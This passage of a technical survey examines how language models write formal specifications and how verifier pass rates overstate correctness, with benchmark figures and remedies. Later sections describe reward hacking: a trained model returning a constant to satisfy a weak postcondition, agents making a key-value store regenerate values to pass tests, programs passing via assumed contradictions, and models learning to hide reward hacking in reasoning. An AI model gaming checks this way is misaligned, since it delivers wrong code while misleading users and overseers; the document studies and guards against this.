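| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 (14.6%) | 83 (9.2%) | 48 | 35 |

GPT-5.4 mini's specifications accepted more faulty programs than correct ones, though the collection contains nearly twice as many faulty programs. For all three models, specifications that accepted a faulty program more often described the faulty behavior as correct than merely failed to exclude it. A specification that describes the fault as correct, like the leap-year postcondition that repeats the function's own formula, accepts the wrong answer and may reject the right one.

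The low percentages for faulty programs are less reassuring than they look, because Frama-C could prove little about complicated programs, whether correct or faulty. It verified 29 of GPT-5.4 mini's 67 well-formed specifications for faulty programs without branches or loops. For faulty programs with nested loops it verified only 4 of 114, but it also verified none of the model's specifications for correct programs with nested loops.

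A failed proof does not show that a specification is faithful. By Wang and colleagues' count, only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a faithful specification, whichever model wrote it. They labelled the specifications automatically by running each one on test cases, and the labels agreed only moderately with human judgement. They also couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's 727 well-formed specifications, many of which were complicated, so the true share for GPT-5.5 may be higher.

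### Suspected causes

The most obvious possible explanation is that models copy from the code, and they do draw on it heavily. For the correct C programs, GPT-5.5's specifications verified 183 times when it saw only the code and 126 times when it also saw the problem statement. Wang and colleagues give the example of a problem that defines a diamond of cells step by step, with each order adding a border to the previous one. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. From the code alone, GPT-5.5 wrote a postcondition with that formula, which Frama-C proved at once. When it also had the problem statement, it wrote the step-by-step definition, which is closer to the task, but Frama-C couldn't prove that the definition agrees with the formula.

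Copying the code even helps when the code is correct. In *POSTCONDBENCH*, GPT-5 wrote strong postconditions for 29.0% of the methods when given only the code, but for 17.7% when given only the comments. The benchmark's mutants are all altered versions of the code, so a postcondition that restates the code will catch them.

It is less certain that the faulty C programs *caused* the faulty specifications. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the experiment with the code hidden. A contest problem that misled a human competitor could mislead a model in the same way, and the model's specification would then match the fault without copying it from the program.

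A second possible cause is selecting specifications based on whether they verify. Houdini is good evidence that such selection can produce empty specifications even without a language model. It starts with many candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. Houdini had the highest success rate in *Spec-Harness*, with 94.2% of the easier methods verified, but in nine tenths of its specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input. Several of the prompting methods also repeat their attempts until the verifier accepts one. But selection by a verifier can't be the whole explanation, because the models in *POSTCONDBENCH* wrote weak postconditions without having to pass a verifier.

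Vague requests are a third possible cause, with the least evidence. Lahiri's example of removing duplicates shows that an ambiguous request can have two precise readings. The drop from 29.0% to 17.7% when GPT-5 saw only comments fits this explanation, since comments leave out details, but it fits the copying explanation equally well. Contest problems are unusually precise, yet GPT-5.3 Codex still got 42% of their specifications wrong. Isolating the effect of vagueness would require giving a model vaguer and more precise versions of the same request, which neither of these benchmarks does.

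### Remedies

Researchers have tried several ways of getting better specifications. The rows below use different measures, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Remedy | Model | What counts as success | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five attempts instead of one | GPT-5 | true and catches every mutant | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Five attempts instead of one | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | the same | 20.7% | 29.2% |
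| A short guide to the notation | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | the same | 20.7% | 28.3% |
| Separate scores for each condition | gpt-6.1-sol in Codex | three-quarters standard | 43% | 58% |
| Separate scores for each condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | the same | 38% | 45% |
| Requirement first, then repair | GPT-5.4 mini | faithful specification for a faulty program | 24.6% | 32.2% |
| Requirement first, then repair | GPT-5.5 | the same | 26.0% | 27.8% |

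The first remedy gives the largest improvement for GPT-5, but it counts a method as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds, and somebody still has to find out which one did. The guide to the notation mainly prevents false postconditions. With it, 81.4% of Claude's postconditions were true, so the gap between the share that were true and the share that were strong widened. The guide's gain in the table may also be slightly too large, because *POSTCONDBENCH* added the guide to prompts containing both code and comments, while the 20.7% is an average that includes prompts with only one of them.

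Better prompts alone seem to help only a little. *Spec-Harness* used an automatic optimiser to rewrite prompts for GPT-4o based on the verifier's error messages. This improved a poor prompt, but no rewritten prompt led to more verified methods than the best human-written one.

Changing the feedback worked better. The researchers gave coding agents a tool that reports four scores, which show whether the precondition and the postcondition each reject too much or accept too much. For the `changeCase` contract, these scores would show that the precondition needs loosening and the postcondition needs tightening. The percentages in the table are averages over two collections of 120 Java methods, scored on test cases that the agents never saw. Codex improved clearly on both collections. Claude Code improved clearly on the easier one, but its gain on the harder one could be due to chance.

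The stronger specifications were also harder to prove within the limit of ten tool calls. On the harder collection, the share of methods that Claude Code verified fell from 68% to 45%. But many of the specifications that had verified before were weak, and the share of verified specifications that met the three-quarters standard rose from 34% to 61%.

The tool treats the existing program's outputs as correct, so if the program is wrong, the tool will reward a specification that matches the faulty behavior, and the error will not show in the scores. This feedback suits code that people already trust, such as an old library that needs contracts.

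Wang and colleagues designed a method called RULER for code of unknown quality. The model first works out the contract from the problem statement alone. It then sees the program and revises the specification in response to Frama-C's messages. A second model acts as judge and can end the process even if the proof has failed, because the proof of a faulty program should fail. The first step alone changed almost nothing. The revisions helped the two weaker models, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse after them, and the number of specifications that matched the program's faulty behavior didn't reliably fall.

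Errors by the judge may be part of the difficulty. In the trial by Agarwal and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5.3 Codex approved 26% of its own faulty specifications and rejected 8% of those that passed every test.

Tests that people have written in advance provide information that comes from neither the code nor the model. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, each of 110 Dafny programs came with a few calls and their expected results. Dafny tries to prove each expected result from the contract alone, without running the program, so a weak postcondition fails even if the program is right. The weak postcondition by Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned at the start was for a search that should return −1 when a value is missing. The postcondition restricted the result only when the result was −1 or at least 0, so it also allowed −2. Dafny verified the program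 against this postcondition but couldn't prove from it that searching for 2 in [3, 2, 1, 3] returns 1.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together made up to ten attempts per program, and 106 of the 110 contracts were logically equivalent to those of experts. That is far better than any result in *POSTCONDBENCH*, but the programs were mostly short textbook exercises, and the models saw working code and a description as well as the tests. The tests and the verifier also had few weak postconditions to catch. They explained only 7 of the 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 that the researchers examined, not counting syntax errors and time-outs.

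Of the four contracts that differed from the experts', one had a postcondition that was too strong and three had preconditions that admitted inputs the description excluded. Ordinary tests had missed all four. The researchers caught them with a second kind of test, a statement that Dafny should *fail* to prove. For example, if a search may return any position of a value, Dafny shouldn't be able to prove from its contract that it returns the first. When the researchers reported these failures to Claude Opus 4.5, it corrected all four contracts.

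## What a passed check shows about model-written code

People who generate code with language models often keep only the programs that pass a check and report a pass rate, the share of programs that the check accepted. The pass rate doesn't show how many of the programs that passed are wrong.

### Wrong programs among the accepted ones

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 600 of them right and 400 wrong. All the right programs pass the check, and some of the wrong ones also pass because the specification is too weak.

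| | 10% of wrong programs pass | 50% of wrong programs pass |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs accepted | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 40 | 200 |
| Pass rate | 64% | 80% |
| Wrong share of accepted programs | 6.25% | 25% |

If r is the share of candidates that are right and w is the share of wrong candidates that the specification lets through, then

pass rate = r + (1 − r)w

wrong share of accepted programs = (1 − r)w / (r + (1 − r)w)

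The weaker specification has the higher pass rate, so anyone who compared the two by pass rate would choose the worse one. A pass rate gives only the sum r + (1 − r)w, and very different values of r and w can produce the same sum. All of these give 64%:

| Right candidates (r) | Wrong candidates let through (w) | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 10% | 6.25% |
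| 28% | 50% | 56.25% |
| 0% | 64% | 100% |

The same specification gives less assurance on harder tasks. If it accepts 10% of wrong programs and only 20% of the candidates are right, 29% of the accepted programs are wrong.

Verifiers also reject right programs when they can't find a proof. If Dafny could prove only half of the 600 right programs and still accepted 40 wrong ones, the share of accepted programs that are wrong would rise from 6.25% to 12%. This is realistic because a program that returns a constant needs no loop invariants and is easy to prove. The calculation also treats w as fixed, but training a model to pass a weak check can raise it.

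The direct way to measure what share of accepted programs are wrong is to check them by some other means, such as tests the model never saw. Small samples can mislead. If 6.25% of accepted programs are wrong, a random sample of 20 has more than a 25% chance of containing no wrong programs, and a sample of 50 has a 4% chance.

### Accepted without a postcondition

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examined what Dafny had proved about thousands of programs written by Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes a program in Dafny and revises it in response to errors the verifier reports. Dafny then translates the program into Python. Claude wrote ten programs for each problem in HumanEval and in two collections of mostly harder problems. The last row of the table is calculated from the researchers' counts.

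| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs that refer to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Accepted and tested programs that fail hidden tests | 6.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had still proved, for example, that they finish and never read outside an array, but not that they return the right answer.

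The prompt probably explains most of this. It contained an example method with no postcondition, followed by test cases written as `expect` statements, and the model copied this pattern. Dafny assumes an `expect` statement is true during the proof and checks it only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore object to summarising the earlier system's results with an acceptance rate, not to the system itself, which worked as its designers intended.

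The LiveCodeBench figures also put a lower limit on w. Dafny accepted 3,629 programs that then failed the hidden tests and rejected 819 others. Even if every rejected program was wrong, Dafny let through at least about 82% of the wrong ones.

For the row about separate specifications, the researchers checked whether a postcondition mentions a function or condition defined in a separate specification file. The postcondition `ensures r == 2 * x` fails this check although it determines the result completely. The full contract for `find_max` would also fail if it were written out in place. A postcondition that mentions a separately defined condition passes even if that condition is always true. A missing reference therefore doesn't prove that a contract is empty, and the 1.9% isn't the share of programs with a meaningful contract. The 94.7% is firmer evidence, because a method with no postcondition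 has no stated requirement on its result.

Programs with a postcondition passed the hidden tests less often than programs without one (80.2% versus 94.2% on HumanEval). The model may have written more postconditions for difficult problems, so this gap doesn't show that writing them makes programs worse.

Hidden tests can be too weak as well. HumanEval+ adds tests to HumanEval's programming problems, and only 1,270 of the 1,640 programs passed it. By that standard, at least 22% of the accepted programs were wrong, instead of 6.5%.

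### Verified programs that fail hidden tests

A stricter system lowers these numbers, but not to zero. Vempaty and colleagues built one, called VCG, in which separate agents plan the program, write its specifications, write the code and work on the proofs. VCG counts a component as verified only if Dafny accepts it, at least one postcondition refers to the separate specification, and the component passes the examples in the problem description. Dafny then translates the result into Rust.

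| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Verified but fail hidden tests | 124 | 229 |
| Share of verified programs that fail | 11.48% | 14.82% |

The 229 failures are 14.8% of the verified programs and 3.3% of all attempts. Users of such a system receive only the verified programs, so the 14.8% figure is the one that matters to them.

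Weak specifications are only one possible cause of these failures. Dafny's translation into Rust could contain a bug, the expected answers could be wrong, or a correct program could run out of time. The researchers didn't sort the failures by cause.

Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also had specifications that passed checks of the precondition and postcondition, including a trial of the postcondition on known right and wrong outputs. The other 781 programs appeared to be right, but their specifications didn't pass. In those cases, the proof gives little reason to trust the program beyond what the tests already showed, and the faulty specification could later let through a wrong change to the code.

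Counting only answers whose specification, program and proof are all correct, VCG scored 535 out of 6,870 on these problems, or 7.8%. The best previously published score was GPT-5.5's 5.5%, though the two systems had different budgets and different opportunities to repair their work. Reporting only Dafny's verdict could have put VCG's score at 22.5%.

### Benchmarks that supply the specification

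Some benchmarks avoid part of the problem by giving the model a finished specification. The model writes only the program and the proof, a task that Bursuc and colleagues call vericoding. A model could still try to pass the check without doing the task, so they prevented models from editing the specification and used a script to reject answers that contained `assume(false)` or Lean's `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. In Dafny and Verus, they also marked some definitions as usable only in proofs, so that a program couldn't call the specification's own formula for the answer.

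These precautions prevent a model from weakening the specification, but they don't help if the specification was already weak. The researchers read five solved tasks for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. When a specification allowed a trivial implementation, models sometimes gave one, which the researchers counted as correct behaviour because the task was to satisfy the specification. The share of weak specifications among all tasks is probably lower than 9%, because the researchers read only solved tasks and weak specifications are easier to satisfy.

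For the same reason, they separately scored the 4,006 Lean tasks from one source. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of those tasks, which had weaker specifications, but only 17.9% of the other Lean tasks. The 4,006 tasks came with unit tests that might have exposed trivial implementations, but the researchers didn't run those tests in this experiment.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
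|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

No single model achieved the results in the last column, though people often quote them as if one had. The gaps between languages reflect different tasks and translations as well as the difficulty of each language.

*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the languages easier to compare by using the same contracts in all three. The benchmark has 77 textbook algorithms, many harder than the usual vericoding tasks. Experts wrote and reviewed the specifications. For some of the hardest ones, they also proved in Lean that every clause is necessary, by showing that removing it would allow unwanted behaviour. This test finds redundant clauses, but it can't show that nothing is missing.

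After the verifier accepts a program, a language model judges whether it implements the requested algorithm. The table gives the number of problems solved, out of 77.

| Model | Language | Accepted by the verifier | Also accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Dafny | 43 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Verus | 20 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Lean | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten attempts | Lean | 20 | 11 |

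In Dafny, the judge rejected 12 of Gemini's 43 accepted programs, or 28%. Zhao and colleagues found two main reasons for such rejections. Some programs passed by assuming a contradiction or leaving out a proof. Others used a simpler algorithm than the task required. For example, one task requires union-find, a data structure that tracks which items belong to the same group, with path compression, which speeds up later searches. A version without path compression gives the same answers more slowly, so a contract that covers only the answers accepts it. The 28% therefore does not measure how many programs give wrong outputs. The judge can also make mistakes, as other models did when they judged specifications.

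These scores belong to models from 2025, and they understate what the best models of late 2026 can prove.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The largest example of what models can now prove is a project by Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, meaning it runs the software on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes.

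A fuzz test passes its input to the library through a small function, its entry point. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these. Each theorem has the same form:

for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion

A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. No fuzzer could try all the inputs the theorem covers, because the number of inputs has more than 150 million digits.

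OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines in the proof language Rocq. While working on them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

| Question | Do the proofs answer it? |
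|---|---|
| Can an input under 64 MB crash the program through one of the 239 entry points? | Yes, it can't, within the modelled environment |
| Does the library return the right output? | No, except where an assertion checks it |
| Are functions that these entry points never reach safe? | No |
| Is the program safe when it uses several threads or loads other libraries as it runs? | No |
| What happens if the hardware misbehaves? | No answer |
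| Is the version on an ordinary laptop safe? | Not directly, as the proofs are about code compiled for RISC-V processors |

This theorem is an extremely weak specification of an XML library. A program that ignores its input and exits immediately would satisfy it, just as it would satisfy the "no crash" pattern in property-based testing.

The weakness matters less here than it would for newly generated code, because people had written these libraries and used them for years, and nobody chose them for satisfying the theorem. It matters more for the fixes. A change could prevent a crash by refusing inputs that the library ought to handle, and the theorem would still hold. A library's own tests might catch such a change.

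Code that passes a check can still contain other kinds of bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as violations of the unwritten rules for how software should behave, and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a program can show one customer another customer's invoice without crashing.

A narrow property still has advantages. A reader can understand "no crash" without knowing what each library does, and one review of its definition is enough for all 123 libraries. It also addresses a serious danger, since *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory-safety bugs. That share must vary a lot between programs, because many languages prevent most of these bugs automatically, but libraries written in C have no such protection.

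The same project produced two proofs of much stronger properties. One shows that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to the published standard. For the other, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language and proved it correct against a formal description of how Python behaves. That description could be wrong, so the researchers compared the interpreter with the standard Python interpreter on more than 1.7 million random programs. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the differences were known edge cases.

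### What "verified" leaves out

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reported the library project under a headline about verifying 123 libraries. Its summary correctly mentions only security properties, but a reader of the headline could easily conclude that the libraries have no bugs.

The case for relying on proofs is still strong. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) prefers AI-written code with a checked proof to AI-written code that a person has reviewed. Reviewers get tired and overlook unusual inputs, while a proof covers every input. A small program can check the proof, so nobody has to read it. If models make proofs easy to produce, most companies will lose their main reason for not using them.

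Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, accept much of this. They welcome a case in which the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had a model formalise some of the company's software and got 16 bug fixes from a few short prompts. But they object to treating such work as proof that the code is correct. If a model writes the formal description of the program, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the description or the specification, a valid proof may show little about the real program.

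In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of the protocol code in Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the protocol, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

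*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a system for cryptographic code that leaves only the proofs to AI. Conventional tools translate the Rust program into Lean, and the specifications come from separate libraries of cryptographic definitions. A translation tool can have bugs too, but fixing one corrects every program it affected. The approach works only if somebody has already written a good specification, which is more likely for standard cryptography than for a company's booking system.

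Proving things about compiled code also reduces what one has to trust, because a bug in the compiler can't invalidate the proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes such a proof about a complete program for x86, the type of processor in most servers and many laptops. The Anthropic proofs have the same advantage.

Keles (2026) replies in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people still have to trust a great deal, including the formal descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a program. Keles's larger complaint is that people say "formally verified software" instead of saying which properties of which program they verified. The phrase worked tolerably well when proofs took experts years, because an expert who proved something trivial would have lost colleagues' respect. A model can now produce such a proof in minutes,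 and few people will read what it proved. Keles contrasts this with a bug report, which anyone can confirm by running the program.

Two cases support the demand for precision. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced the formal verification of "all of the core RV-64 chips" (software components) of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. After a bug came to light in SP1 Hypercube, Gunton (2026) had to explain in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a second case, in which someone fuzzed a verified implementation of zlib and found a buffer overflow. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, which the proof didn't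 cover.

Neither case is an argument against proofs, since unverified software has the same kinds of bugs and more. The two sides mostly agree about what a proof establishes. Keles is optimistic about formal verification and says the library project stated its limits and assumptions properly. They disagree about how much readers can infer from the word "verified", and the critics are right on that point, because people currently use the word for a program with no postcondition, a library that can't crash and an operating system kernel proved to do exactly what its specification requires.

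### What to report beside a pass rate

Vempaty and colleagues ask anyone who publishes an acceptance rate to add a check of whether the proofs refer to a specification, a check of whether the specification fits the task, or preferably both. Keles asks for a list of what is proven, what is trusted and what is neither. Taken together with the calculation at the start, these suggest the following:

- The property, in a sentence that a non-specialist can read, with the inputs it covers.
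- Who wrote the specification, and whether the model that wrote the program could change it.
- The number of accepted programs with no postcondition, or with one that accepts a trivial implementation.
- The share of accepted programs that fail tests the model never saw. This estimates the wrong share directly, though it will be too low if the tests are weak.
- Test results for the *rejected* programs as well. With these, a reader can estimate both r and w, and see how many right programs the verifier turned away.
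- The number of attempts allowed for each task.
- Everything the proof takes for granted, such as unproved contracts, the translation from one language to another and the model of the machine.

Most of this takes little work once the programs exist, because counting postconditions takes milliseconds per program and most benchmarks already have hidden tests. A fuller report on the LiveCodeBench programs would include three results: Dafny accepted 92.2% of 10,550 programs, about one in nine of those had a postcondition, and 38.4% of the accepted programs that could be tested gave wrong answers or failed in some other way.

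## Programs optimised against a weak specification

The calculations in the previous section assumed that a fixed share of wrong programs pass the check. That share can rise if people use the check to train a model or steer a search, because the process favours any program that passes.

Suppose a task has the loose postcondition `result >= 0`, and a model attempts it in two ways. In 99% of attempts, it tries to write the intended program. This is hard, so only 5% of these attempts are correct and pass the verifier, and the rest fail. In the other 1%, it returns 0, which is wrong but always passes. Suppose each round of training reweights the two kinds of attempt in proportion to how often the verifier accepts them.

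| Round | Attempts that return 0 | Accepted by the verifier | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 17% | 21% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 80% | 81% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 99% | 99% | 0.1% |

At the start, wrong programs were rare accidents. After three rounds of training, the pass rate is high, but almost none of the programs are correct. In practice the model would also get better at solving the tasks properly, which would slow the shift towards wrong programs. But a program that returns 0 is easy to prove, and it passes every task with the same loose postcondition.

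### Dafny as the reward

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports signs of this drift in a real model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 618 tasks from the vericoding benchmark and kept another 265 for validation. Each task had a description, a contract and an empty method body.

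For each task, the model wrote eight programs. A program earned 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but didn't verify, and 0 otherwise. Programs that changed the contract or switched off the proof also earned 0. Training then compared the eight programs with one another:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one program returns a constant and passes verification, while the other seven are honest attempts that don't compile. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the constant program has an advantage of about 2.6 and each honest attempt has one of about −0.4. The model therefore becomes less likely to attempt the task honestly.

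Over roughly 200,000 calls to Dafny, the mean reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, then fell to 0.539 by the end, when the reward on the training tasks had reached 0.752. Tan's summary gives the rise as 2.2% to 58.1%, but these mean rewards include credit for programs that compiled but did not verify. The share of programs that verified at the peak must have been between 53% and 58%.

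Tan looked at the model's answers to five validation tasks at each checkpoint. The verified programs were short, often a few lines or a single call to an existing function, and they became more alike from one checkpoint to the next. One task, *Cowbell Packing*, had the postcondition `result >= 0`, and the model's whole program was `result := 0`.

Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm, and its specification included this function:

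```
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int
{ a * b - a - b + 1 }
```

The postcondition required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, so the model called that function. Unlike the constant program, this one returns the right answer, so the contract isn't too weak. This still harms training, because the model earns the full reward without working anything out.

Tan also found that the model settled on templates that compile even when they don't verify. This may be because the formula for the advantage divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the reward. If one program out of eight compiles and none verifies, the one that compiles earns only 0.1, but its advantage is again 2.6. On hard tasks, training therefore reinforces compiling as strongly as it reinforces a complete proof elsewhere.

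Tan doesn't report how often any of these three patterns occurred, and five tasks are too few for an estimate. The examples prove that the model earned rewards for trivial programs, but they don't show how much of the rise in reward came from such programs.

### Training a model to write specifications

A model that writes specifications can create a weak one as well as exploit one. *Re:Form* (2025) trained a model to write Dafny specifications for existing code, and reports that rewarding the model whenever a specification verified led it to write weak specifications that verified trivially.

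The researchers added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a trusted reference. Dafny can check whether a specification is that strong, but somebody has to supply a good reference for every program.

*SpecRL* also uses a simpler safeguard: it gives no reward for clauses such as `ensures true` and `requires false`. Without it, an empty specification that verifies could score higher than a meaningful one that doesn't. But banning particular clauses won't exclude every tautology, so the reward must also measure how much a specification rules out.

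Weak contracts can affect training data in the same way. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions systems such as AlphaVerus that use a verifier to filter programs while a model improves itself. If the programs that pass become examples for the model, a tautological postcondition admits every program that terminates without a run-time error.

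Tautologies are easy to overlook in examples. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on repairing proofs, introduces Verus with a function that takes a natural number n and has the precondition n ≥ 0. This precondition is harmless because it is always true, but a model that copied the pattern in its postconditions would write contracts that any output satisfies.

### A key-value store that didn't keep its values

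A search can exploit a weak check without any training. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) presents Jitskit, in which AI agents write a complete key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. The agents revise the program over many rounds to make it faster, and each version must pass a set of correctness tests.

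In one run, there was no progress for about 12 rounds, and then the store suddenly became about six times faster. The jump surprised a human reviewer, who inspected the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads values.

The benchmark computed each value from its key and a small seed. The agent noticed this, so its program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on every read. In the researchers' usual set-up, with 250 million keys and 100-byte values, the values take up 25 GB but the seeds only 4 GB, so the whole workload fitted in memory. Every read returned the right bytes, and the tests passed.

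Ion Stoica, one of the researchers, later described the case at a conference. Lorica (2026) reports in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* that the agent "had stopped storing data". This is slightly overstated, since the program did store the seeds. But a customer who saved a photograph in this store would not get it back.

Jitskit's agents found other shortcuts. In a record of real requests from Meta, the keys were closely packed whole numbers, so an agent used each key directly as a position in an array. This design would fail for text keys or widely spaced numbers. When an added test scrambled the keys, the agent had to write a proper lookup, which reduced its speed by 17%. Liu and colleagues point out that the original design would be legitimate for a customer whose keys are packed like this, but that the specification should then include this condition.

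### The requirement gap and the model gap

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a program can pass a check and still fail its users. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. The *model gap* is the difference between the conditions assumed in the check and those in the real world. ("Model" here means a description of the environment, not a language model.) A weak specification has a requirement gap. Bentley's binary search failed because of a model gap, since its proof assumed that integers never overflow.

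The researchers find both gaps in the key-value store. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply, and the benchmark used values that the program could predict. They argue that both gaps need fixing, because making the test values unpredictable would not add the missing requirement.

The claim about the requirement is open to doubt. The sample specification in Liu and colleagues' paper already requires a read to return the last value written. A store that regenerates the benchmark's values breaks this rule as soon as a client writes any other value. If the same rule applied during that run, the requirement was good enough and the fault lay in the benchmark.

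Another of their examples is a clearer case of a requirement gap. Some neural networks consist of many parts, called experts, that share the work. An optimiser improved its score for balancing the load by sending no work to some experts. More realistic test data would not have prevented this, because the objective didn't require the optimiser to use every expert.

Krentsel and colleagues also describe an *evaluation gap*, in which the check accepts a program that breaks the written requirement under the assumed conditions. This usually happens because the tests cover too few cases. A proof can close this gap but leaves the other two open. *Cowbell Packing* had no evaluation gap, because 0 is at least 0.

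### Exploiting a gap and making a mistake

A wrong program can pass a check without exploiting it. Krentsel and colleagues use the term *reward hacking* only if the unwanted behaviour improves the program's score and the optimisation process selects the program for that reason. Suppose a program fails when two threads change the same data at once, and the tests don't catch it. This is an ordinary mistake if the bug was there by accident, but it is reward hacking if an agent removed the locks that prevented such collisions because the program ran faster without them. The agent doesn't need to intend deception.

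Many wrong programs that pass are only mistakes by this definition. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming tasks, in which 7.8% of the supposedly correct solutions failed the developers' own tests. They classify these as wrongly accepted programs without evidence of reward hacking.

One program rarely settles the question. `result := 0` could be a learned shortcut, or a placeholder from a model that had no better idea. The following evidence is more useful:

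- **The score depends on the fault.** If repairing the fault makes the score fall, the process had a reason to favour it. The key-value store would lose its extra speed if it had to keep the values.
- **The fault becomes more common during training.** Ordinary mistakes should become rarer, or at least have no reason to spread. Tan's short, repetitive programs point to selection, but counts from before and after training would be stronger evidence.
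- **The behaviour changes when someone closes the gap.** In the run on Meta's data, the agent wrote a proper lookup only after the test with scrambled keys.

It is sometimes unclear whether optimisation caused a fault. One of Jitskit's stores silently drops a new value if it can't find a free place within 64 steps, which "should be extremely rare" according to a comment in the code. Searching for longer would take time, so the speed test may have favoured the fault. The agent may also have misjudged how often it would happen. Measuring the store's speed with a complete search would help to show whether the speed test played a part.

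The model's written reasoning can also provide evidence, but Ma and colleagues warn against relying on it during training. They cite earlier research in which penalising reasoning that revealed reward hacking taught models to hide it.

More tests of the same kind will catch more accidental mistakes, but an optimising search can adapt to any test whose results it receives. Krentsel and colleagues therefore recommend withholding some test inputs until the final evaluation. *AIChilles* (2026) describes a tool that looks for valid workloads on which an AI-optimised program does worse than the human-written original. The tool found weaknesses that the fixed benchmarks had missed.

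### Freezing the specification

Ma and colleagues trained models to write Dafny programs and proofs for a fixed specification. After each submission, an audit compares the specification with the original and looks for assumptions that replace part of the proof. The result of the audit outweighs the verifier's:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
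| Specification altered | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumption used in place of a proof | −2 or lower |

A partial proof earns credit for each requirement it establishes, and a program that doesn't compile earns none of this credit. The environment counts the requirements before the model starts, so the model can't raise its score by adding something trivial to prove, such as the loop invariant `true`.

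Training with partial credit raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score from 66.1% to 93.5% on new tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written programs. Training with a pass-or-fail reward raised it to 71.0%. Both versions included the audit, so the comparison shows the value of partial credit but doesn't measure how much cheating the audit prevented.

In a separate experiment, the model also had to fix the problem in a real code repository. The share of fixes that passed hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. This is better evidence of useful learning than the verifier's results alone, because the model never saw those tests.

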